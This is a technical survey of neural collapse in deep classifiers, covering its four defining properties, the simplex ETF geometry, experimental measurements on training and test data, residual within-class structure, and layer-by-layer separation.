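# Neural collapse and the low-dimensional structure of trained classifiers

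## What neural collapse is and what counts as a degree of freedom

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern in the last layer of neural network classifiers. It appears when training continues after the network labels almost every training example correctly. The network's internal representations of the examples in each class converge to nearly a single point, and these points, one per class, spread out into a highly symmetric arrangement. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, reported the pattern in a range of standard image classifiers and named it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list it among a few coarse properties of trained networks that obey simple equations.

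A network may describe each image with 512 numbers, yet after collapse on a ten-class problem those numbers vary in only nine independent ways. Researchers have found similarly small counts elsewhere in trained classifiers. The loss curves sharply in only a few directions, and the training gradients lie mostly in a small subspace. It is harder to tell whether collapse causes these other patterns, and easy to get the answer wrong without specifying which directions each count refers to.

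### Classifiers, losses and curvature

A classifier sorts inputs, such as images, into C classes. In a deep network, all the layers before the last compute a feature map h, which turns an input x into a vector h(x) of p numbers, the last-layer features. The last layer is linear. It uses a weight matrix W, with one row w_c for each class c, and a bias vector b to compute C scores, Wh(x) + b. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

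Training adjusts the parameters (W, b and everything inside h, often millions of numbers) to lower a loss, which measures how far the scores are from the correct labels. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, where each class's probability is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. The squared loss is the squared distance between the scores and a target vector with a one in the correct class's position and zeros elsewhere.

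Gradient descent moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, the vector of the slopes of the loss L with respect to every parameter. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters and η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Most training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks the parameters towards zero through either a penalty in the loss ("coupled") or a separate step ("decoupled"). *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that a network needs the coupled form to come close to collapse.

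The terminal phase of training begins when training error reaches about zero and lasts while the loss keeps falling, which can be a long time. Suppose a ten-class network scores the correct class 5 points above each of the other nine, giving a cross-entropy of about 0.06. Doubling all the scores leaves the answer unchanged but lowers the loss to about 0.0004. In *Neural Collapse*, a review of the early theory, Kothapalli (2022) points out that scaling up the outputs without limit drives the loss toward zero, so no finite solution is best unless something limits the size of the outputs.

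The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. A covariance matrix describes the spread of a set of vectors. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of that spread, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The number of nonzero eigenvalues is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. The singular values of a matrix M are the square roots of the eigenvalues of MMᵀ.

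The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Its eigenvalues measure the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvectors. The loss rises steeply along an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue and is almost flat along one with an eigenvalue near zero.

### The four properties

Take a balanced training set, with n examples in each class, and write h_{i,c} for the features of example i in class c. The class mean μ_c is the average of these over i, and the global mean μ_G is the average of the class means. "Centred" will always mean "after subtracting μ_G". Two covariance matrices separate the scatter inside the classes from the scatter between them:

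Σ_W = average over i and c of (h_{i,c} − μ_c)(h_{i,c} − μ_c)ᵀ

Σ_B = average over c of (μ_c − μ_G)(μ_c − μ_G)ᵀ

Their sum is the total covariance of the features, Σ_T. Papyan and colleagues define neural collapse by four limits, which the network approaches as training goes on:

- NC1, variability collapse: Σ_W → 0, so every example's features move onto the class mean.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF): the centred class means approach equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
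- NC3, self-duality: Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0, where the columns of M are the centred class means. Up to scale, the classifier's weights and the means become the same vectors.
- NC4, nearest class mean: the class with the highest score, argmax_c ⟨w_c, h⟩ + b_c, becomes the class with the closest mean, argmin_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

The usual measure of NC1 is tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C, where tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse. It compares the variation within classes with the variation between them, and rescaling the features leaves it unchanged. Σ_W alone is a poor measure because it also shrinks when all the features get smaller.

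Papyan and colleagues proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4, provided that the last layer is the best one for its features. For the squared loss, NC3 can be derived from a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe, which gives the best linear classifier on fixed features as W = (1/C)MᵀΣ_T⁺. Under NC1 the within-class part of Σ_T vanishes, so Σ_T = Σ_B = MMᵀ/C, and the formula reduces to W = M⁺. Under NC2 the nonzero singular values of M are all equal, so M⁺ is a multiple of Mᵀ. W is therefore proportional to Mᵀ, which is NC3.

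The highest score then belongs to the class with the largest inner product ⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩. Since the centred means have equal length, this class also has the nearest mean, which is NC4. The same result holds, by a companion theorem, for the maximum-margin classifier, which gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards when the features are fixed and linearly separable. In both cases, NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2.

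### The simplex ETF for three classes and for ten

The cosine of −1/(C − 1) follows from centring. Suppose C unit vectors sum to zero and every pair has the same cosine. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) × cosine, which must be zero, so the cosine is −1/(C − 1). No set of C unit vectors can have all its pairs further apart than this, because the squared length of the sum would be negative.

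With three classes, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, so the means form an equilateral triangle, which lies in a plane however many dimensions the feature space has. With four classes, they form a tetrahedron. With ten classes, the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification* (2024) gives this angle as the optimum for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The ten means span nine dimensions of a feature space that might have 512. With a thousand classes, the angle is 90.06 degrees, so maximally separated means are almost perpendicular.

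The general formula is

M = α U √(C/(C − 1)) (I − 11ᵀ/C)

where I is the C × C identity matrix, 1 is a column of C ones, α is a scale and U is a p × C matrix with orthonormal columns. It is easiest to read from the right. Start with C perpendicular unit vectors, subtract their average, stretch the results back to length one, and let U place the figure somewhere in the feature space. The figure needs room. As *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) points out, a perfect simplex ETF requires that C be at most the feature dimension plus one.

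The same recipe explains why some papers count C dimensions and others count C − 1. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, for example, define collapse in earlier layers by class means that are perpendicular to one another and equal in length, which span C dimensions. Subtracting their average turns them into a simplex ETF, which spans C − 1. The extra dimension is the global mean, which is often nonzero because many networks pass their features through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Zhu (2025), in *Emergency of Low-dimensional Representations in Deep Models*, notes that the last layer's bias term compensates for a nonzero mean.

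### Where the low rank comes from

NC1 alone is enough to explain the drop from 512 dimensions to nine, without the symmetric arrangement. If NC1 holds exactly, the matrix whose columns are the Cn centred feature vectors has at most C distinct columns, which are the centred class means, each repeated n times. Those means sum to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others, and the rank is at most C − 1. This bound holds wherever the means are. They could have very different lengths, or all lie on one line, in which case the rank would be one.

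NC1 can hold without NC2 when the training set is unbalanced. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) recounts a result called minority collapse. In a simplified model where some classes have far more examples than others, the means of the rare classes merge, the classifier can no longer tell those classes apart, and the features occupy fewer than C − 1 directions. Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, stress that the simplex ETF describes only balanced data, and derive a different geometry that covers both balanced and unbalanced data.

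NC2 makes the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ_B equal. If the centred means form a simplex ETF of unit vectors, Σ_B has C − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, each equal to 1/(C − 1). For three classes, the means form an equilateral triangle. Along the axis through one corner, the corners sit at 1, −1/2 and −1/2, so their mean square is 1/2. Along the perpendicular axis they sit at 0, √3/2 and −√3/2, and the mean square is again 1/2, as it is along any other line through the centre in the triangle's plane. For ten classes in a 512-dimensional space, Σ_B has nine eigenvalues of 1/9 and 503 zeros.

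This description is exact only in the limit. In a real network the within-class scatter is small but not zero, and a little scatter in every direction gives the feature matrix full rank. Saying that measured features "have nine dimensions" therefore means that the leading nine directions contain more of the variance than some chosen threshold.

### What "preferred" can mean

People often describe a low-dimensional pattern by saying that the network has "preferred directions", which is right for neural collapse in one sense and wrong in two others.

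Collapse determines a subspace, the span of the centred class means, and C particular points within it, but it does not determine a preferred set of axes. Because the nonzero singular values are equal, the spread is the same in every direction within the subspace. With ten classes, principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the axes of greatest spread, would therefore return nine arbitrary axes. The ten centred means are special directions, but they cannot serve as independent axes because the subspace has only nine dimensions and no two of the means are perpendicular.

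The position of the subspace in the feature space is also open. Markou, Ajanthan and Gould (2024), in *Guiding Neural Collapse*, note that every choice of U gives another simplex ETF. Ten class means in 512 dimensions amount to 5,120 numbers. Their shape depends only on the 45 distances between pairs, and NC2 requires those distances to be equal, which imposes 44 conditions. The other 5,076 numbers stay free: 512 for the global mean, one for the scale and 4,563 for the orientation. "Low-dimensional" therefore describes how the features vary across examples, which is in nine directions, and not the range of positions the frame could take in feature space.

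The definition of neural collapse allows any orientation of the simplex ETF, but the orientation could still affect how a particular network performs. Zhu describes an experiment on CIFAR-10 that replaced the trainable last layer with a fixed simplex ETF and cut the feature dimension from 2,048 to 10. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that a network can adapt to an orientation chosen in advance.

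Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon*, offer evidence to the contrary, though I would not rely on it heavily. They trained the same network ten times from the same random seed, each time with a differently rotated fixed classifier. All ten runs fitted the training data equally well, but the gap between the best and worst test accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the network and dataset.

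The feature spaces had 6 dimensions for ten classes and 64 for a hundred, too few for a simplex ETF, so the frames were of a related but less symmetric kind. Changing only the random seed can also shift test accuracy by several tenths of a percentage point.

### Three claims about few directions

The evidence on low-dimensional structure bears on three different claims, which are easy to run together because each involves a number close to C.

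The claim about features is that the last-layer features of the training examples occupy about C − 1 of the p available directions. The claim about curvature is that the Hessian has a few large eigenvalues, called outliers, often about one per class, and a bulk of eigenvalues near zero. The claim about learning is that the parameter changes that reduce the loss lie in a few directions. In its strongest form, this last claim would make it possible to describe training with a few changing quantities, called an effective dynamics, instead of all the parameters. The first claim concerns the feature space, which has hundreds of dimensions, and the other two concern the parameter space, which may have millions.

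Papyan and colleagues suggested in a short remark that collapse explains the Hessian's outliers, but Garrod and Keating observe that they gave no mathematical justification. Curvature depends on how the scores respond to a small change in each parameter. For the last-layer weights W, this response depends only on the features h(x), so it is identical for images whose features have collapsed to the same point. For a weight in the first layer, the response also depends on the pixels and on everything in between, so it can differ between two photographs of cats with the same last-layer features. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with ten scores each, so there could be up to 500,000 different responses, and collapse in the last layer does not by itself make them align. A derivation therefore needs some further assumption about the earlier layers.

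Low-dimensional features don't imply that learning was also low-dimensional, because neural collapse describes only the state that training approaches. A network could reach the same final features along a nearly straight line or along a path that moves through thousands of directions.

Curvature also does not settle the claim about learning, even when the gradient lies almost wholly in the top subspace, the span of the Hessian's C leading eigenvectors. Consider a loss with two parameters, L = ½(100a² + b²), starting from a = b = 1. The gradient is (100, 1), so 99.99 per cent of its squared length lies along the sharply curved direction a, although both parameters are equally far from the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent brings a to zero in one step, while b shrinks by one per cent per step and takes about 230 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Now suppose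 that noise in SGD keeps moving a away from zero by 0.1. Each displacement adds a gradient component of 10 along a, compared with at most 1 along b. About 99 per cent of the gradient's squared length then still lies along a, even though almost all the lasting progress is along b.

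## Measurements of last-layer features

The four properties of neural collapse are limits, and every real network stops training after finitely many steps, so measurements can only show how close a network has come to them. This closeness depends on the dataset, on whether the network trained on the measured images, and on which directions of variation the measure counts.

### The 2020 experiments

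Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional network on seven image datasets. Five of the datasets have ten classes: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (both photographs of animals and vehicles). CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes and ImageNet has a thousand. The networks were VGG, a plain stack of layers; ResNet, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input; and DenseNet, in which layers receive the outputs of earlier layers as well as the one directly before them. The team adapted the depth to the dataset, using, for example, an 18-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a 152-layer one for ImageNet.

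The experiments used the same number of training images for every class, which meant cutting MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600. They did not use data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of the images, so each network trained on exactly the same images in every epoch (a full pass through the data). With augmentation, the network would also have had to bring the features of all the altered copies to the class mean.

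Papyan and colleagues trained the networks with cross-entropy loss, using SGD with weight decay, for 350 epochs (300 on ImageNet). They divided the learning rate by ten twice during training. They tried 25 learning rates on each of the 18 smaller dataset-network pairs and ten on each of the three ImageNet pairs, for a total of 480 trained models. For each pair they kept the model with the best test error in the last epoch, so the published results describe 21 selected models. They took the terminal phase to start when training accuracy reached 99.9 per cent (99.6 per cent on ImageNet), because mislabelled images can keep a network from reaching 100 per cent.

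They followed six quantities, each of which would be zero under complete collapse:

| Property | Quantity |
|---|---|
| NC1 | tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)/C on the training images |
| NC2, equal lengths | Standard deviation of the centred means' lengths, divided by their average length |
| NC2, equal angles | Standard deviation of the cosines over all pairs of centred means |
| NC2, widest angles | Average distance of those cosines from −1/(C − 1) |
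| NC3 | Squared distance between Wᵀ and M, each scaled to unit size |
| NC4 | Share of test images for which the network's answer is not the class with the nearest training mean |

All six fell during training and kept falling after the training error reached zero. The lengths and angles of the classifier's weight vectors changed in the same way as those of the class means. A network in the terminal phase is therefore still changing a good deal internally, although its predicted labels for the training images have stopped changing.

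The angle measurements are weaker evidence when there are many classes. For a thousand classes the target cosine is −0.001, but independent random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space typically have cosines within about 0.02 of zero, so cosines close to the target would be unremarkable. For ten classes the target is −0.11, which random directions would rarely match across all 45 pairs.

### Accuracy and robustness after zero error

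Papyan and colleagues also compared test accuracy at the first epoch that had zero training error with test accuracy at the last epoch. The table gives both as percentages, with the three decreases in bold.

| Dataset | VGG | ResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.40 → 99.56 | 99.32 → 99.71 | 99.65 → 99.70 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.92 → 93.31 | 93.29 → 93.64 | 94.18 → 94.35 |
| SVHN | 93.82 → 94.53 | 94.64 → 95.70 | 95.87 → 95.93 |
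| CIFAR-10 | 87.85 → 88.65 | 88.72 → 89.44 | 91.14 → 91.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.03 → 63.85 | 66.19 → 66.21 | **77.19 → 76.56** |
| STL-10 | 65.15 → 68.00 | 69.99 → 70.24 | 67.79 → 70.81 |
| ImageNet | 47.26 → 50.12 | **65.41 → 64.45** | **65.04 → 62.38** |

The median change is +0.35 percentage points and the mean is +0.50. Three pairs (VGG and DenseNet on STL-10, and VGG on ImageNet) gained nearly three points each, and the mean change over the other 18 is only about +0.1. Several of the small gains amount to a few images, such as DenseNet's 0.05 points on CIFAR-10, which is five of the 10,000 test images. Choosing the learning rate by test error in the last epoch also biases the comparison towards gains, because it favours runs that happened to improve late.

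To measure robustness, they ran DeepFool on 100 test images per pair. DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the network switch its answer. The size of that change relative to the size of the image rose by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245 between zero error and the last epoch. The mean is about ten times the median, which indicates that a few pairs improved a lot and most improved slightly. They had expected some gain because the nonzero singular values of a simplex ETF are all equal, and such a matrix doesn't amplify noise in some directions more than in others. But that argument covers only the last layer, and DeepFool changes pixels, so the change passes through all the earlier layers first.

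These comparisons don't show that collapse causes either gain, because each is between two moments in the same run, and much else changes in between. The scores grow, the gap between the correct class and the others widens, and the learning rate may drop, which often raises test accuracy by itself. Separating these effects would require runs that train just as long without collapsing. In three cases, accuracy also fell as collapse continued.

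Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that collapse on the training set is not sufficient for good test accuracy, since a network can collapse perfectly on its training images and give random answers on everything else. It is not necessary either. Earlier work by Nakkiran and others found that networks that see each example at most once can match the accuracy of fully trained ones, even though they never fit a fixed training set closely enough to collapse on it.

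Collapse and accuracy can have a common cause. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) proves this for a two-stage training procedure on data whose classes are well separated. This training produces both approximate NC1 and a test error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of training examples. In this setting, both occur because the data are easy to separate, and neither has to cause the other.

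### Why NC3 and NC4 follow, and why a simplex ETF

Some of the six measurements had to fall together, since NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4. In the squared-loss proof, where w_c = λ(μ_c − μ_G), Webb and Lowe's result also fixes the bias, b_c = 1/C − λ⟨μ_c − μ_G, μ_G⟩. The score of class c is therefore

1/C + λ⟨μ_c − μ_G, h − μ_G⟩

and the bias does the work of centring the features.

The experiments used cross-entropy, and the companion proof for that loss concerns the maximum-margin classifier, which is the W with the smallest total squared length that satisfies ⟨w_c − w_c′, h⟩ ≥ 1 for every example h of class c and every other class c′. If the features are centred and collapsed, each h equals its centred class mean m_c, so the requirement becomes ⟨w_c − w_c′, m_c⟩ ≥ 1 for every ordered pair of classes. The features are scaled here so that ‖m_c‖² = (C − 1)/C.

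Papyan and colleagues replace all these conditions by one weaker condition. Sum over c′, average over c, and use the fact that the centred means add up to zero. The result is

Σ_c ⟨w_c, m_c⟩ ≥ C − 1

The shortest weights that satisfy this single condition are w_c = m_c. They also satisfy every original condition, because ⟨m_c − m_c′, m_c⟩ = (C − 1)/C + 1/C = 1, so they are the maximum-margin weights. This is NC3, and NC4 follows as before. Without the symmetry of NC2, the means would have unequal lengths or angles, some of the original conditions would fail for w_c = m_c, and the weights would have to differ from the means.

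Both proofs assume that the last layer is optimal for its features, although in practice the layer and features change together. This assumption seems to hold well for the squared loss. In AIhub's *Investigating neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), Han, Papyan and Donoho describe a follow-up that reproduced collapse under that loss with three networks on five datasets. The classifier stayed close to the least-squares optimum for the current features at roughly every point in training. When the classifier is this close to the optimum, measurements of NC3 and NC4 add little independent confirmation, and the evidence for collapse depends on NC1 and NC2.

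Papyan and colleagues offer an argument from coding theory for why the means should form a simplex ETF, which neither proof explains. A sender picks at random one of C codewords μ_c, each of length at most one, and a channel adds Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction. The receiver must guess the codeword with a linear classifier. The codewords stand for class means and the noise for within-class scatter. As σ goes to zero, the probability of error behaves like exp(−β/σ²), up to less important factors, so the codewords that make errors rarest are those with the largest β.

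An upper bound on β comes from considering only two codewords. The best possible test between them errs when the noise along the line joining them exceeds half their distance d, which gives an exponent of ½(d/2)² = d²/8. The closest pair therefore limits the whole code. Among C vectors of length one, some pair must have a cosine of at least −1/(C − 1), so the smallest squared distance is at most 2C/(C − 1). This gives

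β ≤ C/(4(C − 1))

The simplex ETF reaches the bound when the receiver picks the nearest codeword, and Papyan and colleagues prove that the only other arrangements that do are its rotations and reflections.

The simplex ETF's advantage over other arrangements can be tiny. Perpendicular codewords of length one have d² = 2 and β = 1/4, so the simplex ETF improves the exponent by a factor of C/(C − 1), or 11 per cent for ten classes and 0.1 per cent for a thousand. The argument also assumes vanishing, evenly spread noise and derives what an ideal designer would choose. It does not show that gradient descent reaches the same arrangement.

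### How complete the collapse is on training data

On harder datasets, the features remain far from their class means. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, estimate from the 2020 curves that the NC1 ratio ended near 0.0001 on MNIST and above 1 on the most difficult ImageNet runs. They also compare the typical spread of a class with the length of its mean vector. For a ResNet-18 they trained on MNIST, the spread was about 0.00075 of that length. For ImageNet it was 0.33, a figure they take from Cui and colleagues. The ImageNet classifier's weight vectors had roughly equal lengths, but the angles between them varied, and the vectors for easier classes were further from the rest.

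Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, early stopping and data augmentation. The last two cannot explain the 2020 ImageNet runs, which used no augmentation and continued past zero error. Difficulty also does not depend only on the number of classes. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained fully connected networks with 4,096 units in each hidden layer, using the squared loss. They measured an NC1 ratio that fell from 48 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100, lower than the 0.034 they reached on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, against 5,000 for CIFAR-10, which may have helped.

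Those ImageNet networks classified nearly all their training images correctly despite a ratio above 1. This is possible because the scatter within a class can be spread over many dimensions. Suppose that a thousand class means form a simplex ETF of unit vectors and that the scatter is equal in all 999 directions of their span. A ratio of 1 then corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.03 in each direction. The scatter adds up over the 999 directions, so a typical example lies about as far from its class mean as that mean lies from the centre. But along the line to another class mean, the boundary is 0.7 from the class mean, or 22 standard deviations. With ten classes, the same ratio would put the boundary only about two standard deviations away. Classes can therefore be well separated long before they collapse, and NC1 ratios are not comparable between datasets with different numbers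 of classes.

The ratio also excludes any scatter perpendicular to the span of the centred means, because multiplying by Σ_B⁺ removes it. Take two classes whose means sit at +1 and −1 on one axis, with a within-class standard deviation of 0.01 along that axis and 5 along a second. The NC1 ratio is 0.00005, which suggests near-perfect collapse, but almost all the variance lies along the second axis. A low ratio alone therefore does not show that the features occupy C − 1 dimensions. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026), a study of texture classifiers, defends leaving such variation out of a similar measure on the grounds that it does not affect the model's predictions. This is a good reason when studying classification, but not when measuring the dimension of the features.

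*BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model that matches images of organisms to their taxonomic names. After extensive training, differences between individuals of the same species remained in directions orthogonal to the differences between species. The species also far outnumbered the model's 768 feature dimensions, so a simplex ETF was impossible.

Hui and colleagues used a stricter measure, which divides the average squared distance of examples from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. It includes scatter in every direction. On training images, it fell to near zero in many settings, which supports the low-dimensional description there, but a noticeable amount of variation remained in others, such as VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

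Networks trained only briefly retain more within-class scatter. *The Sign Code* (2026) measured fully connected networks of many widths and depths after 80 epochs on SVHN, and within-class scatter still exceeded between-class scatter in most of them. Yet in the widest networks, the angles between class means were close to those of a simplex ETF, so a network can score well on NC2 without within-class collapse. The classes could already be recognised from the signs of the activations alone.

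In the experiments of *Flat oceans* (2026), the network also had to be nonlinear for its features to concentrate. This happened in three families of nonlinear networks, to a degree that varied with the activation function and the layer, but not in a control that used the identity as its activation function. A linear map can remove the differences within a class only by discarding whole directions, and on natural images those directions also help distinguish the classes.

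A few researchers reject neural collapse more broadly. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* argues that features in deep networks, and in the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects, do not support it. This is unsurprising for the visual cortex, which undergoes nothing like hundreds of passes through a fixed set of labelled images. Given the measurements on MNIST, the claim is too general for artificial networks, but it fits ImageNet classifiers trained in the usual way.

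### Collapse on test data

The NC1 and NC2 figures so far are for training images. Hui and colleagues asked whether new images collapse too, and defined two versions of test collapse. In the strong version, the features of every new image land on the mean of its correct class. In the weak version, they land on one of C points, but possibly the wrong one. Both versions hold the number of training examples fixed while training time goes to infinity.

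The strong version cannot hold in general, because it would have to hold even for a network trained on ten examples, whose features would then determine the best possible classification of every new image. The weak version is possible in principle, since layers added to an ordinary classifier could replace its features with a vector marking the predicted class. It is still demanding, because a continuous range of images must map to exactly C points.

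The experiments covered MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks trained until the loss was below 0.00001. In every setting, test variation levelled off well above zero and far above the training variation. The weak version was also tested for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the centres of clusters in the test features in place of class means. The remaining variation was smaller but still substantial.

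Han, Papyan and Donoho, in contrast, told AIhub that they did observe collapse on test data, "but at a much slower rate". The two groups disagree partly about the definition of collapse. Test variation does shrink during training, and Han and his co-authors count this as slow collapse. Hui and colleagues use the term only for variation that would vanish if training continued indefinitely, and their curves show no sign of that.

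*Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves that the within-class variance of the training images differs from that of the whole population by at most order 1/√n, where n is the number of examples per class. Collapse on the training set therefore carries over to new images as n grows, and halving the bound takes four times as many images per class.

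Hui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, stopping each run at the same very low loss. Larger training sets gave less variation on test images but more on training images. Ranking the networks by training collapse would have reversed their order by test accuracy. The researchers caution that the result depends on stopping at a finite time, since they would expect endless training to bring training variation to zero for every size of training set.

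In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the class probabilities that a network assigned to test images at different points in training. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the probabilities shifted much more for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This would be expected if misclassified images lie between the clusters, where a small movement of the boundary changes the answer, but the study measured outputs and not the features themselves.

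### What the remaining variation contains

If features also collapsed completely on new images, they would retain only each image's predicted label. Hui and colleagues give the example of a network trained to sort the ten types of CIFAR-10 image into two groups of five. If its features collapsed completely on test images, five types would share each point, so no classifier using these features could identify the ten types with more than 20 per cent accuracy.

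Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, ran a similar experiment on real networks and got a very different result. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs with little in common, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. By the usual measures of NC1 and NC2, the features collapsed to five points in a simplex ETF. Within each cluster, however, the two original classes formed separate smaller clusters that were still there after 1,000 epochs.

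They then tried to recover the ten classes without using the original labels. They reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points together. A standard clustering algorithm then split each of the five clusters into two, giving each training image one of ten reconstructed labels. They trained a linear classifier on the network's original features with these labels, matched the ten groups to the class names in the most favourable way, and tested the classifier on the CIFAR-10 test set. Its accuracy was above 93 per cent, about the same as that of a ResNet-18 trained on the original ten labels.

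A small amount of variation can contain this much information because accuracy depends on the distance between groups relative to their scatter. Two groups 0.01 apart are easy to distinguish if each has a scatter of 0.001, even when the five main clusters are a full unit from one another. The measured dimension of the features therefore depends on how much variance a direction must account for to be counted. Five collapsed clusters span four dimensions, but ten distinct subclusters can span nine, with the extra five directions accounting for very little of the variance.

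Early in training, the features grouped by the original ten classes, and the pairs of classes that shared a label merged only later. When Yang and colleagues instead split every class at random into two, giving 20 labels, the features again formed ten groups first. The similarity of the images thus shapes the features before the labels do, and training on the labels never fully removes its effect.

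How much of the finer structure remains depends on the classes. With CIFAR-100's official groups of five related classes, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together, while buses, pickup trucks and trains in the same group separated from them. Crabs and lobsters also stayed mixed. Classes in random groups of five separated much better. Architecture also matters. ResNet and DenseNet kept the finer structure of CIFAR-10, but VGG did not.

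Yang and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and data drawn from four well-separated clusters, two per label. Under their conditions on the size of the data and the initial weights, gradient descent leaves examples from the same cluster much closer together than examples from different clusters with the same label.

Hui and colleagues found some loss of useful information. They trained networks on two broad groups of classes, saved them at several stages, and fine-tuned each saved network to recognise the individual classes. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the more collapsed networks had lower accuracy after fine-tuning. They had also trained for longer before fine-tuning, so the comparison, like the 2020 accuracy table, can't separate the effect of collapse from that of longer training.

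Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto examined how the units of a layer vary together. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with six hidden layers on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ten times each. For every class, they computed the correlation between each pair of units over the images of that class. They treated the units as a graph, with links weighted by the strength of these correlations, and extracted the strongest set of links that connects all the units without forming a loop. They summarised each class by the sorted strengths of those links, and measured the distance between two classes as the average squared difference between their sorted lists.

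The last hidden layer collapsed by the usual measures. The NC1 ratio ended between 0.0013 and 0.034, and the distance from a simplex ETF, on a scale from 0 to about 1.4, fell from 0.7–1.3 to 0.19–0.27. At the same time, the correlation patterns became less uniform. To test how reproducible the patterns were, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto split the images of each class into two random halves and compared them. The difference between halves grew to between 14 and 242 times its initial value. It was at most 11 per cent of the difference between two classes at the start and between 26 and 72 per cent at the end. The distances between classes also remained very unequal.

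None of this contradicts NC1 or NC2. Correlations don't depend on the size of the variation, so the scatter within a class can shrink almost to nothing while its correlations change arbitrarily. NC2 constrains the positions of the class means, not the correlations within a class. Collapse could even cause the instability between halves. If most images in a class sit almost exactly on the mean and a few outliers provide nearly all the remaining variance, the correlations will depend on which half the outliers fall into.

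Part of the effect comes from silent units, which output zero for every image of a class. Late in training, 24 to 56 per cent of the units in the last hidden layer were silent for a typical class, and most of these were active for some other class. This fits the geometry of ReLU features, which are never negative, so two class means can be perpendicular only if no unit is active in both. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto set the undefined correlations of silent units to zero, which exaggerates the distance between classes with different numbers of silent units. After they removed units that were silent for a fifth or more of the classes, the halves of a class still differed 47 to 217 times as much as at the start on the three ten-class datasets. On CIFAR-100, only 161 of the 4,096 units remained, too few for a reliable result.

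## Measurements in earlier layers, language models and regression

Measurements in image classifiers suggest that networks discard their extra feature dimensions gradually over many layers, rather than in one step just before the classifier. In some architectures, the features are already close to their final dimension many layers before the end. Language models and regression networks have different numbers and kinds of outputs, so measuring them can show whether the count of C − 1 dimensions is specific to classification.

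### Separation layer by layer

Deep neural collapse is the same kind of collapse in layers before the last. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) found that within-class covariance shrinks relative to between-class covariance as images pass deeper into a trained classifier. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) notes that the deepest features are typically closer to collapse than those of intermediate layers, but usually do not reach it exactly.

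He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, proposed a formula for the trend. They measured tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺) after every layer, which is C times the usual NC1 ratio, and called it the separation fuzziness. If D_l is its value after l layers, they found that

D_l ≈ ρ^l D_0

where ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, so every layer reduces the fuzziness by the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, ρ was 0.818. At that rate the fuzziness halves every 3.45 layers, and after 19 layers it is about 2 per cent of its value for the raw pixels.

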